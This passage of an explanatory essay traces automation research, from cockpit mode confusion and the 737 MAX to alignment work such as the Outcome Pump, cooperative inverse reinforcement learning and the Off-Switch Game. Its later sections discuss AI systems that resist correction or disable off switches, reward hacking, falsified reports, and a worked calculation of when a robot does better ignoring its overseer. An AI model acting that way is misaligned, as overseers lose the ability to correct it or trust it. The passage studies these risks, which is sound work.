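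Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the broader view that adding more automation makes its eventual failure harder to handle. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, and the lumberjack effect is named for the idea that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, with Linda Onnasch as first author. The team ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation. A system that chooses an action, for example, ranked above one that only analyses information. They then calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of people's results, on a scale from −1 to +1.

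| What the experiments measured | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

Six of the experiments compared systems that only supported people's analysis with systems that also helped choose the action. In these six, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This suggests that people cope better with a failure if they have been making the choices themselves. But rank correlations measure how consistently performance falls, not how far, and the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students.

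*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a different result for professional operators. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in an earlier exchange that simple and complex systems differ in kind, which would make laboratory results a poor guide to a power plant.

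Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed, but the automation, a computerised system that helped crews follow procedures, never did. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what those readings were at the time. Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings of feeling out of touch with the process did fit the lumberjack effect.

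These are good objections, but the one about the valve matters less for Bainbridge's argument than for the lumberjack effect. She thought automation would leave operators badly prepared to deal with both abnormal plants and faulty computers. The simulator study offers some evidence that trained crews with a working computer can handle an abnormal plant. It doesn't show how they would manage if the computer misled them.

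### The objection to treating people as components

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, applied Bainbridge's idea of irony to her whole field, the study of how people work with equipment. They object that the field treats people as components of a system and compares them with machines by standards suited to machines. By those standards, human variability looks like a defect that training, procedures, design or automation should remove. Hollnagel and Dekker consider it indispensable, because work never goes quite as designers imagine and people have to adapt. In one hospital, for example, technicians had to relabel channels and rearrange a new monitor's display before each heart operation to get what staff came to call the "normal" screen, which let the team follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

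They also identify an assumption, which Bainbridge did not address explicitly, that a machine can take over a person's task with only the intended effects. They call this the substitution principle. It generally holds only for systems whose parts do not interact, and the parts of a control room interact.

Bainbridge too rejected the practice of giving each task to whichever does it better, the person or the machine, because it ignores how the two work together and how the person stays skilled and motivated. Reading her account of fading skills and wandering attention as a description of a poor component misses this objection. It applies with more force to organisations that respond to worries about a machine by adding a human reviewer as if the person were a spare part.

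### From control rooms to AI agents

People who write about AI call this arrangement a "human in the loop", and much of the research on its weaknesses concerns *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes two kinds of error. A person makes an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no alert, and an error of commission by following the system's incorrect directions. The report's examples include Tesla drivers who trusted Autopilot too much. It also describes a case without AI, in which the UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because people believed a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence against it.

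Kahn and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, but they consider automation bias tractable. They recommend qualification standards for users, consistent interfaces, and regular reviews of an organisation's policies. Bainbridge was more pessimistic. Training may stop people from trusting a machine too much, but even an unbiased operator cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when it decides faster and uses more information.

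Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, explicitly applied Bainbridge's warnings to AI in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). She argued that they still hold and added five new ironies, including the difficulty of understanding AI systems and the opacity of their limitations. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, presented her list to the industry it regulates in *five ai paradoxes*. David Bates of Harvard University raised the same concern in medicine at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). He worried that people will oversee AI less closely as it becomes more accurate.

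AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, more closely resemble Bainbridge's automatic plants. In his blog post *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen goes through her argument point by point and predicts that experts who only supervise agents will lose their expertise, while newcomers will never acquire it. He admits the loss is not yet visible, because people have only just begun to work this way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) condenses the argument into the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" and calls for designers to plan for the supervisor's mental limits from the start.

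The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) provides evidence about people supervising coding agents, though not about skills fading over the years. Its 36 participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. More vigilance alone would not have helped them much, since they were already checking but did not know which check would reveal the fault. Their failure is closer to Bainbridge's point about copying down numbers without noticing them than to her half-hour limit.

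That limit probably transfers least well to AI agents in general. It applies to someone watching a display for a rare event as it happens, whereas a programmer can often review an agent's finished code at leisure, before anyone uses it. Human supervision can also improve results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems in which people and agents together outperformed fully autonomous ones, but it also makes clear that this benefit depends on people being able to find unwanted behaviour and respond to it. An agent that worked slowly and simply enough for its reviewer to follow would meet Bainbridge's requirement, but it would lose some of the speed that made it attractive.

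Bainbridge's argument doesn't depend on the machine's objective. A controller with the right objective leaves its operator as short of practice as one with the wrong objective. People who regard AI as ordinary technology can therefore accept the argument as a reason for better displays and more training, while people who expect misaligned AI can accept it as a reason not to rely on human supervisors. Both groups can also use it to extend Norbert Wiener's warning. Wiener was mainly concerned with machines too fast for anyone to stop, and Bainbridge explained why a supervisor might fail even with plenty of time.

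However, Bainbridge's argument does not cover resistance to correction. The controller on the leaking tank masks the leak only because it keeps the water level steady, and it would do the same with no operator present.

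## Glass-cockpit research and machines that surprise their pilots

Bainbridge's operators mostly watched equipment that did one job, such as keeping the liquid in a tank at a steady level. The autopilots in 1980s airliners did many jobs and could switch between them without a command from the pilots. Researchers studying these aircraft found that crews often lost track of what the autopilot was doing. One of them, the engineer David Woods, later connected this problem to Norbert Wiener's literal-minded machines, and then to AI agents.

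### How an autopilot changes mode

A *glass cockpit* is a flight deck in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. Its central equipment is a flight management system, which can fly the aircraft along a stored route from soon after take-off until landing. On the Boeing 737-300, pilots instruct this system by typing the route into a keyboard unit that has many pages of data, and by dialing immediate targets for altitude, speed or heading into a separate panel.

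A *mode* is an operating state that determines which target the autopilot pursues and how. In vertical-speed mode, for example, the autopilot holds a chosen rate of climb, while in level-change mode it holds a chosen airspeed and lets the rate of climb vary. Small labels on the screens show which modes are active.

Pilots can change the autopilot's mode by pressing a button, but the mode also changes automatically when the aircraft reaches a target, such as the altitude at which it should level off. The autopilot can also change modes to protect the aircraft. If pilots in vertical-speed mode ask for a climb so steep that the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the autopilot switches to level-change mode, and the rate of climb can change dramatically even though nobody has touched the controls.

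A pilot can also change the mode without meaning to, because the same action has different effects in different states. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. In the aircraft's "open descent" mode, the engines idle and the autopilot maintains speed by lowering the nose, ignoring any altitude limits in the stored route. One of at least three ways to enter this mode was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. The pilot apparently did this without knowing how close the aircraft was, so had no reason to check the mode labels. The crew discovered the mistake ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

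*Mode confusion* is an operator's mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in. An *automation surprise* occurs when the automation does something its operators did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Mode confusion often causes these surprises, but pilots can also be surprised when they know the mode and are wrong about what it does.

### What pilots did not know about their autopilots

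In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), Earl Wiener reported on a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how its automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage a flight. Among those with more than a year on the 757, about 55 per cent agreed that "there are still things that happen that surprise me", and about 20 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they still did not understand. Wiener said that the three most common questions in glass cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?"

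In a later summary, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* (1990), Earl Wiener wrote that the equipment was reliable and worked "as advertised". It reduced physical work, but it demanded more planning and monitoring and made new and more serious errors possible. He had already coined the phrase "clumsy automation" for equipment that helps most when pilots have little to do and adds work when they are busiest. Wiener also thought that the cockpit findings probably applied to nuclear power, medicine and manufacturing. That is also an argument from analogy, although it compares conventional machinery with other conventional machinery.

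Nadine Sarter and Woods, then both at Ohio State University, asked pilots to describe particular incidents, because a pilot who agrees that the automation is surprising may have in mind anything from a harmless quirk to a near-collision. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 (15 per cent) replied. About two-thirds of these agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that they did not understand all of its modes and features. The incidents they described are more useful than these percentages, which may overstate the problem because few pilots replied and those with a story to tell had more reason to.

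In one report, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots complied but did not change the cruising altitude stored in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started descending, it stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190 before they worked out why. Once they started the descent, the computer set a rate of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path. This set off an alert at air traffic control, and the aircraft accelerated to its maximum permitted speed. Twenty-eight other reports were about mode changes that no pilot had commanded.

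Sarter also watched ten crews in fifteen sessions of training for the 737-300. They learned the routine operations quickly, but even near the end of the course many had trouble with unusual tasks. Some could recite how the automatic throttles behaved in a normal take-off but could not apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

The third study was an experiment with 20 airline pilots. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and six were finishing their training. Each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator, while an instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control. The researchers built the trip around the trouble spots from the first two studies and asked the pilots questions in quiet moments. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks listed, such as changing the route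 or setting up a holding pattern, but the results were different for the harder questions.

| What the researchers asked about | Pilots out of 20 who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| How to abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on | 4 |
| Which two key mode labels would appear during take-off | 5 |
| The height at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| All three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |
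| How the system controls speed in one of its two programmed descents | 9 |
| How it controls speed in the other | 8 |

The take-off question shows what such a gap could lead to. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttles on this aircraft push the levers forward to take-off power. If a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the system, they move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out this step, and one of the four who included it thought it was simply standard procedure. When asked how to leave the approach mode, 14 pilots suggested at least one method that would not have worked. They could lose valuable seconds this way if a controller told them to turn away from another aircraft.

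In another test, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Two indications vanished from the main display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

These numbers do not show how often pilots make such mistakes in service. Sarter and Woods chose the questions because they expected pilots to have trouble with them, and describing how to abandon a take-off is different from doing it. The study also had no comparison group of pilots in an older cockpit. But a pilot needs this knowledge mainly in rare emergencies, so years of uneventful flying would not reveal that it was missing.

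Experience did help pilots avoid one error. Five of the six trainees at some point entered a new target and then forgot to activate a mode that would pursue it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Sarter and Woods suggest that these pilots treated the system like a human colleague, who would take a new altitude as a request to fly to it. Here the old comparison between supervising machines and supervising staff misled the pilots.

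Sarter and Woods next wanted to know whether a newer design would avoid the trouble. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Woods and Sarter, 1997), they collected reports of surprises from pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation has more authority than the Boeing's, and asked how those pilots monitored the automation.

### Strong, silent and difficult to direct

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, described some cockpit automation as "strong but sometimes silent and difficult to direct". It is strong if it has the authority to move the aircraft's controls without an immediate command. It is silent if it gives the crew little indication of what it is doing or about to do. It is difficult to direct if the crew cannot quickly get it to do something else. For example, 14 pilots would have tried to leave the approach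 mode in a way that did not work.

According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when automation acts without a recent command, its users do not fully understand it, and it gives them weak feedback. They also found that crews usually discover the problem from the aircraft's movement, for example when it flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. The displays may have shown the reason earlier, but once the aircraft does something odd, the crew may have little time to recover.

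Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, thought that automation's main fault was its lack of feedback to the crew. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, describes a China Airlines 747 whose outer right engine slowly lost power in 1985. The autopilot corrected the resulting turn until it could correct no further, which hid the problem much as Bainbridge's controllers hide a fault. The aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman suggests that a first officer flying by hand would probably have remarked, well before that limit, that the aircraft needed more and more correction.

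When automation surprises pilots, the information they missed was often technically available. The chapter *Coffee Cups in the Cockpit* describes how Norman and NASA researchers tried to reproduce a real fuel leak in a Boeing 727 simulator. As one wing grew lighter, the autopilot slowly turned the control wheel to keep the aircraft level. A crew member had to turn his head to read a flight chart clipped to the wheel, but neither pilot noticed that anything was wrong.

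A silent human colleague can be just as dangerous. Norman cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to become incapacitated during an approach. The other pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice and correct the problem, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Norman also pointed out that accident rates had fallen as automation spread. He concluded that the fault lay in poor feedback, not in automation itself. His explanation is persuasive for the missing approach signal, which better feedback would have made obvious, but less so for the abandoned take-off, because a pilot has to know about the throttles before pulling them back.

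When researchers showed designers such evidence, some replied that the equipment had "performed as designed", which can be true even when the crew is surprised. Other designers described real constraints, including cost, time, and the need to stay compatible with older aircraft. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) argue in *Behind Human Error* that an investigator should treat an operator's mistake as a place to start looking for causes, not as the final explanation. Woods and Sarter add that most surprises do no harm because pilots work around the awkward parts of the automation. This makes the problems easy for designers to overlook.

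Sarter and Woods proposed fewer modes, more training for unusual situations, and displays that show what the automation will do next. They were doubtful about having the system block mistaken commands, since it would have to infer what the pilot intended and compare that with what the pilot entered. Norbert Wiener thought the Monkey's Paw, which grants wishes literally, lacked a similar ability.

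### Air Inter Flight 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320, flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. It had been descending at about 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times the rate required for the approach.

Pilots of the A320 could set a descent either as an angle or as a vertical speed, and they used the same knob and the same small window for both. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "−3.3". A vertical speed of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as "−33", with the last two zeros left off. At 145 knots an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet a minute over the ground, so the intended angle gives

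14,700 × tan 3.3° ≈ 850 feet per minute.

If the crew entered the same two digits in vertical-speed mode, the aircraft would lose 1,000 feet in 18 seconds instead of 71. Sarter and Woods describe the same problem with different numbers. Pilots say "two thousand five hundred feet" and "two-point-five degrees", but the two settings look almost the same on the display, so a pilot has to check a separate label to find out what the number means.

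The French commission of inquiry did not establish with certainty why the descent was so steep. It favoured explanations in which the crew had confused the two modes or selected the wrong value. It considered a fault in the control panel highly unlikely but did not exclude one. Slides by SA Technologies, a situation awareness company, list the crash as a "possible" mode awareness error. Sarter and Woods were less careful, and named Strasbourg as an example of the danger of too many modes with only the preliminary report to cite. Whatever caused the descent, the crew did not notice that it was about four times too fast. Airbus later changed the display to show all four digits of a vertical speed.

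If the commission's favoured account is right and the crew confused the modes, they had the wrong model of the machine. The autopilot did what they had set it to do, but they expected something else. This kind of failure can also give a machine the wrong purpose, since the autopilot was now pursuing a target that nobody on board wanted. Samuel's misplaced minus sign would have had the same effect on his checkers program. But the autopilot's designers had not given it a bad objective, and a clearer window might have been enough to prevent the crew's mistake.

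### What Woods made of "literal-minded"

Woods's citations link this research directly to Norbert Wiener. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, the slides for a December talk, Woods (2025) credits Wiener with a 1950 warning about "literal-minded machines". Woods defines such a machine as one that cannot check its model of the world against its real surroundings. Its actions would be appropriate if the model were correct, but they do harm because the model is wrong. Woods had given the same account with Erik Hollnagel in 2006, and later did so with Sidney Dekker, Hollnagel's co-author in the critique of human factors.

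This fault differs from the one in Norbert Wiener's best-known examples. A simple test of this reading is whether the harm would still happen if the machine's model of the situation were corrected and its objective left unchanged.

| Case | With a perfect picture and the same objective | With a better objective |
|---|---|---|
| The Monkey's Paw | The son still dies for the £200 | The harm disappears if the wish protects the son |
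| The bottle factory | It still makes unsaleable bottles, since its goal is output | It stops, if the sales figures reach it |
| The war-game machine | It still sacrifices the nation to win on points | It counts survival as part of winning |
| An autopilot with a faulty sensor | It behaves properly | It may still do harm, because the sensor is wrong |

The first three cases come from Norbert Wiener, and a more accurate model of the situation would not help in any of them. Woods is interested in cases like the fourth. In the terms used here, he locates the fault in a wrong model of the situation rather than in a wrong purpose.

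Norbert Wiener's looser use of "literal-minded" in 1954, for machines that cannot learn, gives Woods some support. Wiener's example of a car steered by photoelectric cells also sounds more like a machine with a false picture of its surroundings than one with a bad goal. Woods has identified part of the warning but presents it as the whole, and by 1964 Norbert Wiener was using "literal-minded" for machines given a wrong purpose.

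A defender of Woods could say that people's wishes are part of the world, so the talisman in "The Monkey's Paw" also had a false model because it did not represent how much the father loved his son. This makes the two accounts agree, but only by removing the useful distinction between a false model and a wrong objective. A machine might have a complete and accurate description of what its owner wants and still pursue something else, because its objective does not refer to the owner's wishes. The war-game machine, for example, could correctly predict the death of every citizen.

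The right fix depends on which reading is correct. If the machine has false information about its situation, engineers can add sensors, compare them, and help the crew step in when their data conflict. But better sensors may make matters worse if the machine has the wrong goal, since more accurate information will help it pursue that goal more effectively.

On supervision, however, Woods follows Norbert Wiener closely. Wiener's 1960 sentence was about machines that people could not efficiently interfere with once started. Woods's terms "silent" and "difficult to direct" give two reasons why people might be unable to interfere.

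### The Boeing 737 MAX

Woods and Dekker's main case is the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs with a new control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A textbook described this anti-stall system as working towards a goal opposed to the pilots'.

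MCAS was designed to lower the nose if it rose too far. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, faster than the pilots could move it back with the electric switches on their control columns. It relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to ten seconds. It could do so again five seconds later, and kept reactivating for as long as the false reading persisted.

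Boeing had not described MCAS by name in the pilots' manuals or training before the first crash. The alert meant to warn crews when the two sensors disagreed did not work on about 80 per cent of the fleet. Boeing knew this, but the US aviation regulator learned of it only after the Lion Air crash. In 2015, someone at Boeing had asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The company dismissed the concern and did not treat MCAS as critical to safety.

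The Lion Air crew therefore had to work out why their aircraft kept diving, without knowing that MCAS existed. Before the Ethiopian flight, Boeing had published a procedure for pilots to switch off the electric trim, which moves the stabiliser, and turn a wheel by hand instead. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew switched the electric trim back on to try to regain control, and this reactivated MCAS.

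The crashes show two of the four types of failure.

| Type of failure | Was it present? |
|---|---|
| Wrong purpose | No. Lowering a nose that has risen too far is a reasonable aim |
| Wrong model of the situation | Yes, in both crashes. The sensor reported a steep angle when the true angle was normal |
| Operator's wrong model of the machine | Yes in the first crash, and to a lesser degree in the second |
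| Resistance to correction | No, although the pilots would have had good reason to think so |

The last row needs explaining because MCAS did respond to the pilots. They could interrupt it with their trim switches, and it could start again five seconds after they let go, so its timing depended on what they had just done. But it did not predict what they would do next, and it gained nothing by stopping them. It restarted because a false sensor reading kept satisfying a rule that a designer had written. With an accurate sensor, the struggle would have ended at once.

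The Ethiopian crash also involved a problem that the four types do not capture. That crew knew far more about MCAS than the Lion Air crew had, and they tried the recommended remedy but lacked the physical means to make it work. Accurate knowledge of a machine is of limited use to an operator who cannot overpower it, which is why Woods counts a machine's strength as a separate danger from its silence.

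The MAX is therefore a far better example of Woods's version of a literal-minded machine than of Norbert Wiener's. If there was a wrong purpose, it was the manufacturer's aim of keeping MCAS from attracting extra safety testing. Norbert Wiener, who called organisations "machines of flesh and blood", might have seen that as a fault in one of them.

Woods and Dekker object to the claim, made by some people after the crashes, that the automation had not failed, since the software did what its designers had written. They argue that this defines the system too narrowly. The sensor, the missing alert and the crew's ability to intervene were all part of how the aircraft controlled its height. The objection is sound, and it applies equally when an engineer tests a language model without the tools, data and people it will work with.

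### From the flight deck to AI agents

The December 2025 talk extends this account to AI agents. Woods argues that they will misbehave as people delegate more authority to them, and that "more capabilities mean larger consequences" when they do. One slide shows that mismatches can arise among the machine's model and activity, the changing world, and the human's model of both. In the notation used earlier, this covers a false ŵ and a false â, but it omits the difference between what people want, U, and what the machine pursues, Û. It also omits machines whose behaviour takes account of how people might stop them.

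The account can still be right about AI agents despite that omission. A coding agent that deletes the wrong database, mistaking it for a test copy, has a false picture of its situation, and its user may not know that the agent had permission to delete anything. Such agents can be strong, silent and difficult to direct in Woods and Sarter's sense. But the slides do not show that this is the only way, or the main way, that AI agents misbehave.

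Much of the evidence in the talk comes from older kinds of automation. Woods's "benchmark" is the Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025, in which a failure in one part of a cloud computing service disrupted many apparently unrelated services. Two other large providers, Microsoft's Azure and Cloudflare, had outages within about a month. These outages are good examples of how faults spread between connected systems, but they are evidence about AI agents only if the agents are connected in similar ways. The slides do summarise one study of people working with AI support, which helped on some problems and did harm on others, depending on their difficulty. Explanations from the AI did not improve the joint result.

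For aviation, Woods relies on a 2025 study by Rayo and colleagues, who re-analysed eighteen incidents and accidents. They traced how mismatches developed between the people, the machines and the actual situation, and how crews resolved them. As Woods summarises the results, one automated system can hide another's misbehaviour. A system that compensates for another's fault can also put the aircraft into an unusual state that is even harder to recover from. Connections between systems can turn two supposedly independent backups into a single point of failure. Automatic warnings can miss a fault or raise a false alarm that leads pilots to do the wrong thing.

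The study goes beyond Sarter and Woods's early work by examining a collection of automated systems, whereas the 1993 experiment examined one. It also finds that crews play a central part in resolving trouble by reconfiguring the automation. Because something had already gone wrong in all eighteen events, the study cannot show how often such trouble occurs, and the summary sensibly describes only what automation "can" do. The study's list of mechanisms is useful for anyone who plans to have several AI agents check one another's work.

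One of its findings is that automated systems can "constrain, counteract, and/or overrule" a crew's attempts to rescue a deteriorating situation. In the cockpit, this describes systems like MCAS, which overpowered its pilots because of a bad sensor reading and would have stopped if the reading had been right. A quick reader could also take it to describe an AI system that resists correction. But a machine that worked against its supervisors because it had learned what they were likely to do would need a different remedy, and better sensors might only help it predict them.

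## How alignment writers took up Wiener's warning and automation accidents

Writers on AI alignment used two ideas from the history of automation. One was the machine that grants a wish literally, which they took from Norbert Wiener or arrived at independently. The other was the accident in which automatic systems go wrong faster than anyone can respond, which they took from finance and industry. The first is a problem with the machine's objective, while the second can happen even when every machine has a sensible objective.

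### A wish to rescue someone from a fire

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, published an essay about an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a tiny time machine that can reset time, and its user sets the chance of a reset for each possible outcome. Outcomes that rarely cause a reset become more likely. Suppose that a fair coin causes a reset 99 per cent of the time if it lands heads and 1 per cent of the time if it lands tails. The odds of heads to tails are then

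(0.5 × 0.01) : (0.5 × 0.99) = 1 : 99.

In the essay, the user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device does not understand English, so the user shows it her photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body a long way. If the user forbids explosions, the mother may fall from a window and break her neck. Each patch rules out only one disaster, because the wish covers only her distance from the building and the user also cares about her life, her health and much else. Yudkowsky concluded that a genie is safe only if it judges outcomes by all the standards its user would apply.

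Norbert Wiener had blamed such disasters on incomplete communication about the purpose. Yudkowsky explained why people are likely to leave something out. A human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building, so the person making the wish does not think to forbid it.

The Outcome Pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and pressing it makes a reset almost certain. As the user reaches for it, a burning beam falls and kills the user. Speed, which kept people from stopping other machines, is only part of the explanation here. The device also favours futures in which nobody presses the button, including those in which the user is dead. Without the button, the falling beam would not improve the device's score. By the test used earlier in this history, the device resists correction, even though it has no mind.

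Many readers objected that a superintelligent machine would know what its user meant. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that the essay was about how complicated human values are, and that he had never doubted a superintelligence could understand them. The difficulty is making it care about them. Other readers pointed out that language models trained to follow instructions usually do what people mean, which is good evidence that not every request will go wrong as the one about the burning building did. As a counterexample, ChatGPT kept rhyming when people asked for a poem that did not rhyme, although it could explain what a rhyme was.

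Yudkowsky's essay does not mention Norbert Wiener. A later post on the same online forum pointed out that parts of Wiener's 1960 article closely matched the essay, and quoted his sentence about purpose in full, including the clause about speed and missing data. The two pieces share an idea, but the match does not show that Yudkowsky got it from Wiener. Folk tales are an obvious common source, and people still draw on them. *AIs as Modern Genies* adds Tithonus, who received immortality without youth, and the golem of Prague, and defines a genie as a creature that grants a wish exactly as worded.

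### What an ellipsis removed

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and three colleagues begin *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) with Norbert Wiener's sentence about purpose. They call it one of the earliest explanations of what happens when a powerful autonomous system has an incorrect objective. Their quotation differs from the original in several places.

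| Part of the sentence | Norbert Wiener, 1960 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| The condition | "cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it" | "cannot interfere effectively" |
| The reason for it | "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" | An ellipsis |
| The demand | "had better be quite sure" about the purpose | Unchanged |
| The contrast | "not merely a colorful imitation of it" | Left out |

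The change from "efficiently interfere" to "interfere effectively" hardly matters. Leaving out "colorful imitation" loses a good phrase for objectives that merely resemble what people want, but the paper's examples that follow illustrate the same point. In one, a vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt dumps the dirt so it can clean it up again.

The ellipsis changes the argument by removing Norbert Wiener's explanation of why people cannot interfere, which is that they find out too late. That problem can sometimes be fixed. The bottle manufacturer, for example, could have counted his stock every month. Without the explanation, being unable to interfere looks like a permanent feature of powerful machines, and a perfect objective looks like the only protection. The shortened sentence still applies only when people cannot interfere, so it is fairer to Wiener than a quotation that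 starts at "we had better".

The cut also allows a different explanation, which Russell (2019) gives in *Human Compatible*. The book places Norbert Wiener among the writers who worried about losing control of machines, and argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have a reason to disable its off switch. A machine sent to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, since "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". It doesn't need a survival instinct to have this reason, because staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. Russell says money, computing power and knowledge are useful in the same way.

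This fills a gap in the 1960 article, which compared machines to a clever Greek slave without explaining how a machine would acquire goals of its own. It also changes which remedies would work. A monthly stock count would not save the bottle manufacturer if his factory needed to keep running to meet its target, understood this and falsified the count.

Russell's argument also depends on certain conditions: the machine must have a definite objective, plan some way ahead and have information that people can switch it off. Samuel's checkers program fully met only the first, since it planned just a few moves ahead and had no information about anything outside the game. The argument explains why a capable planner might resist correction, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular trained system plans this way.

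Russell also describes a simpler kind of system, the algorithms that social media companies use to choose posts that users will click on. He argues that such an algorithm can get more clicks by changing users' preferences, because people with more extreme political views are more predictable. He blames these algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, among other things, but his reasoning about clicks doesn't support so large a claim.

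### Learning the purpose instead of fixing it

The remedy in the 2016 paper is closer to Norbert Wiener's reasoning than its quotation of him suggests. Wiener traced the danger to incomplete communication about the machine's purpose, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat alignment as a communication problem. In their game, only the human knows what she wants, but she and the robot are both rewarded according to her preferences. The robot therefore does best by learning those preferences, and she does best by teaching it.

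One of their examples involves paperclips and staples. The human values a collection of them at

θ × (number of paperclips) + (1 − θ) × (number of staples),

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only she knows. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose that θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips, and that the robot starts with no idea of her taste. If she does what is best for her in the first round, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that she likes paperclips, perhaps a lot, and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gets only 1.00 from her own work, but a robot that understands she may be teaching it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Her total rises from 47.84 to 51.

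For that reason, a robot should not assume that everything a person does in front of it is the most efficient way to get what she wants. This assumption is common in *inverse reinforcement learning*, methods that infer a person's goals from behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it can lead to worse results for both the person and the robot.

Like Samuel, they assume that misalignment comes entirely from what the machine has not been told. They write that people could program the correct reward into a machine if they could characterise it, but they are more doubtful than Samuel that people can specify their purposes completely. Neither account covers a system that receives a sound objective in training but learns the wrong lesson from it, like the agent that went to the coin's old position.

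### When a machine should let people switch it off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the same four researchers, models mathematically when a machine would let people interfere with it. The paper starts from a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". It does not cite Norbert Wiener, but it addresses the condition in his sentence about interference.

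A robot whose only aim is to do what is good for its human overseer is considering an action, but is unsure whether she would want it. The robot can act at once, bypassing her; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

In an invented example, the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

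0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

If she always judges correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot should wait, even though it estimates that the action is probably good. It has no reason to stop her from switching it off, because she would do so only if the action were bad.

Now suppose that she judges correctly with probability q. The robot gains the 10 only if the action is good and she sees that it is. It loses the 20 if the action is bad and she misses it:

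0.8 × q × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 20 = 12q − 4.

Waiting is worth more than 4 only if q is greater than 2/3. If the overseer is right 60 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 3.2, so a robot that cares only about her interests does better to ignore her.

The answer also depends on the probability p that the robot assigns to the action being good. The robot should wait only when q is greater than 10p / (10p + 20(1 − p)).

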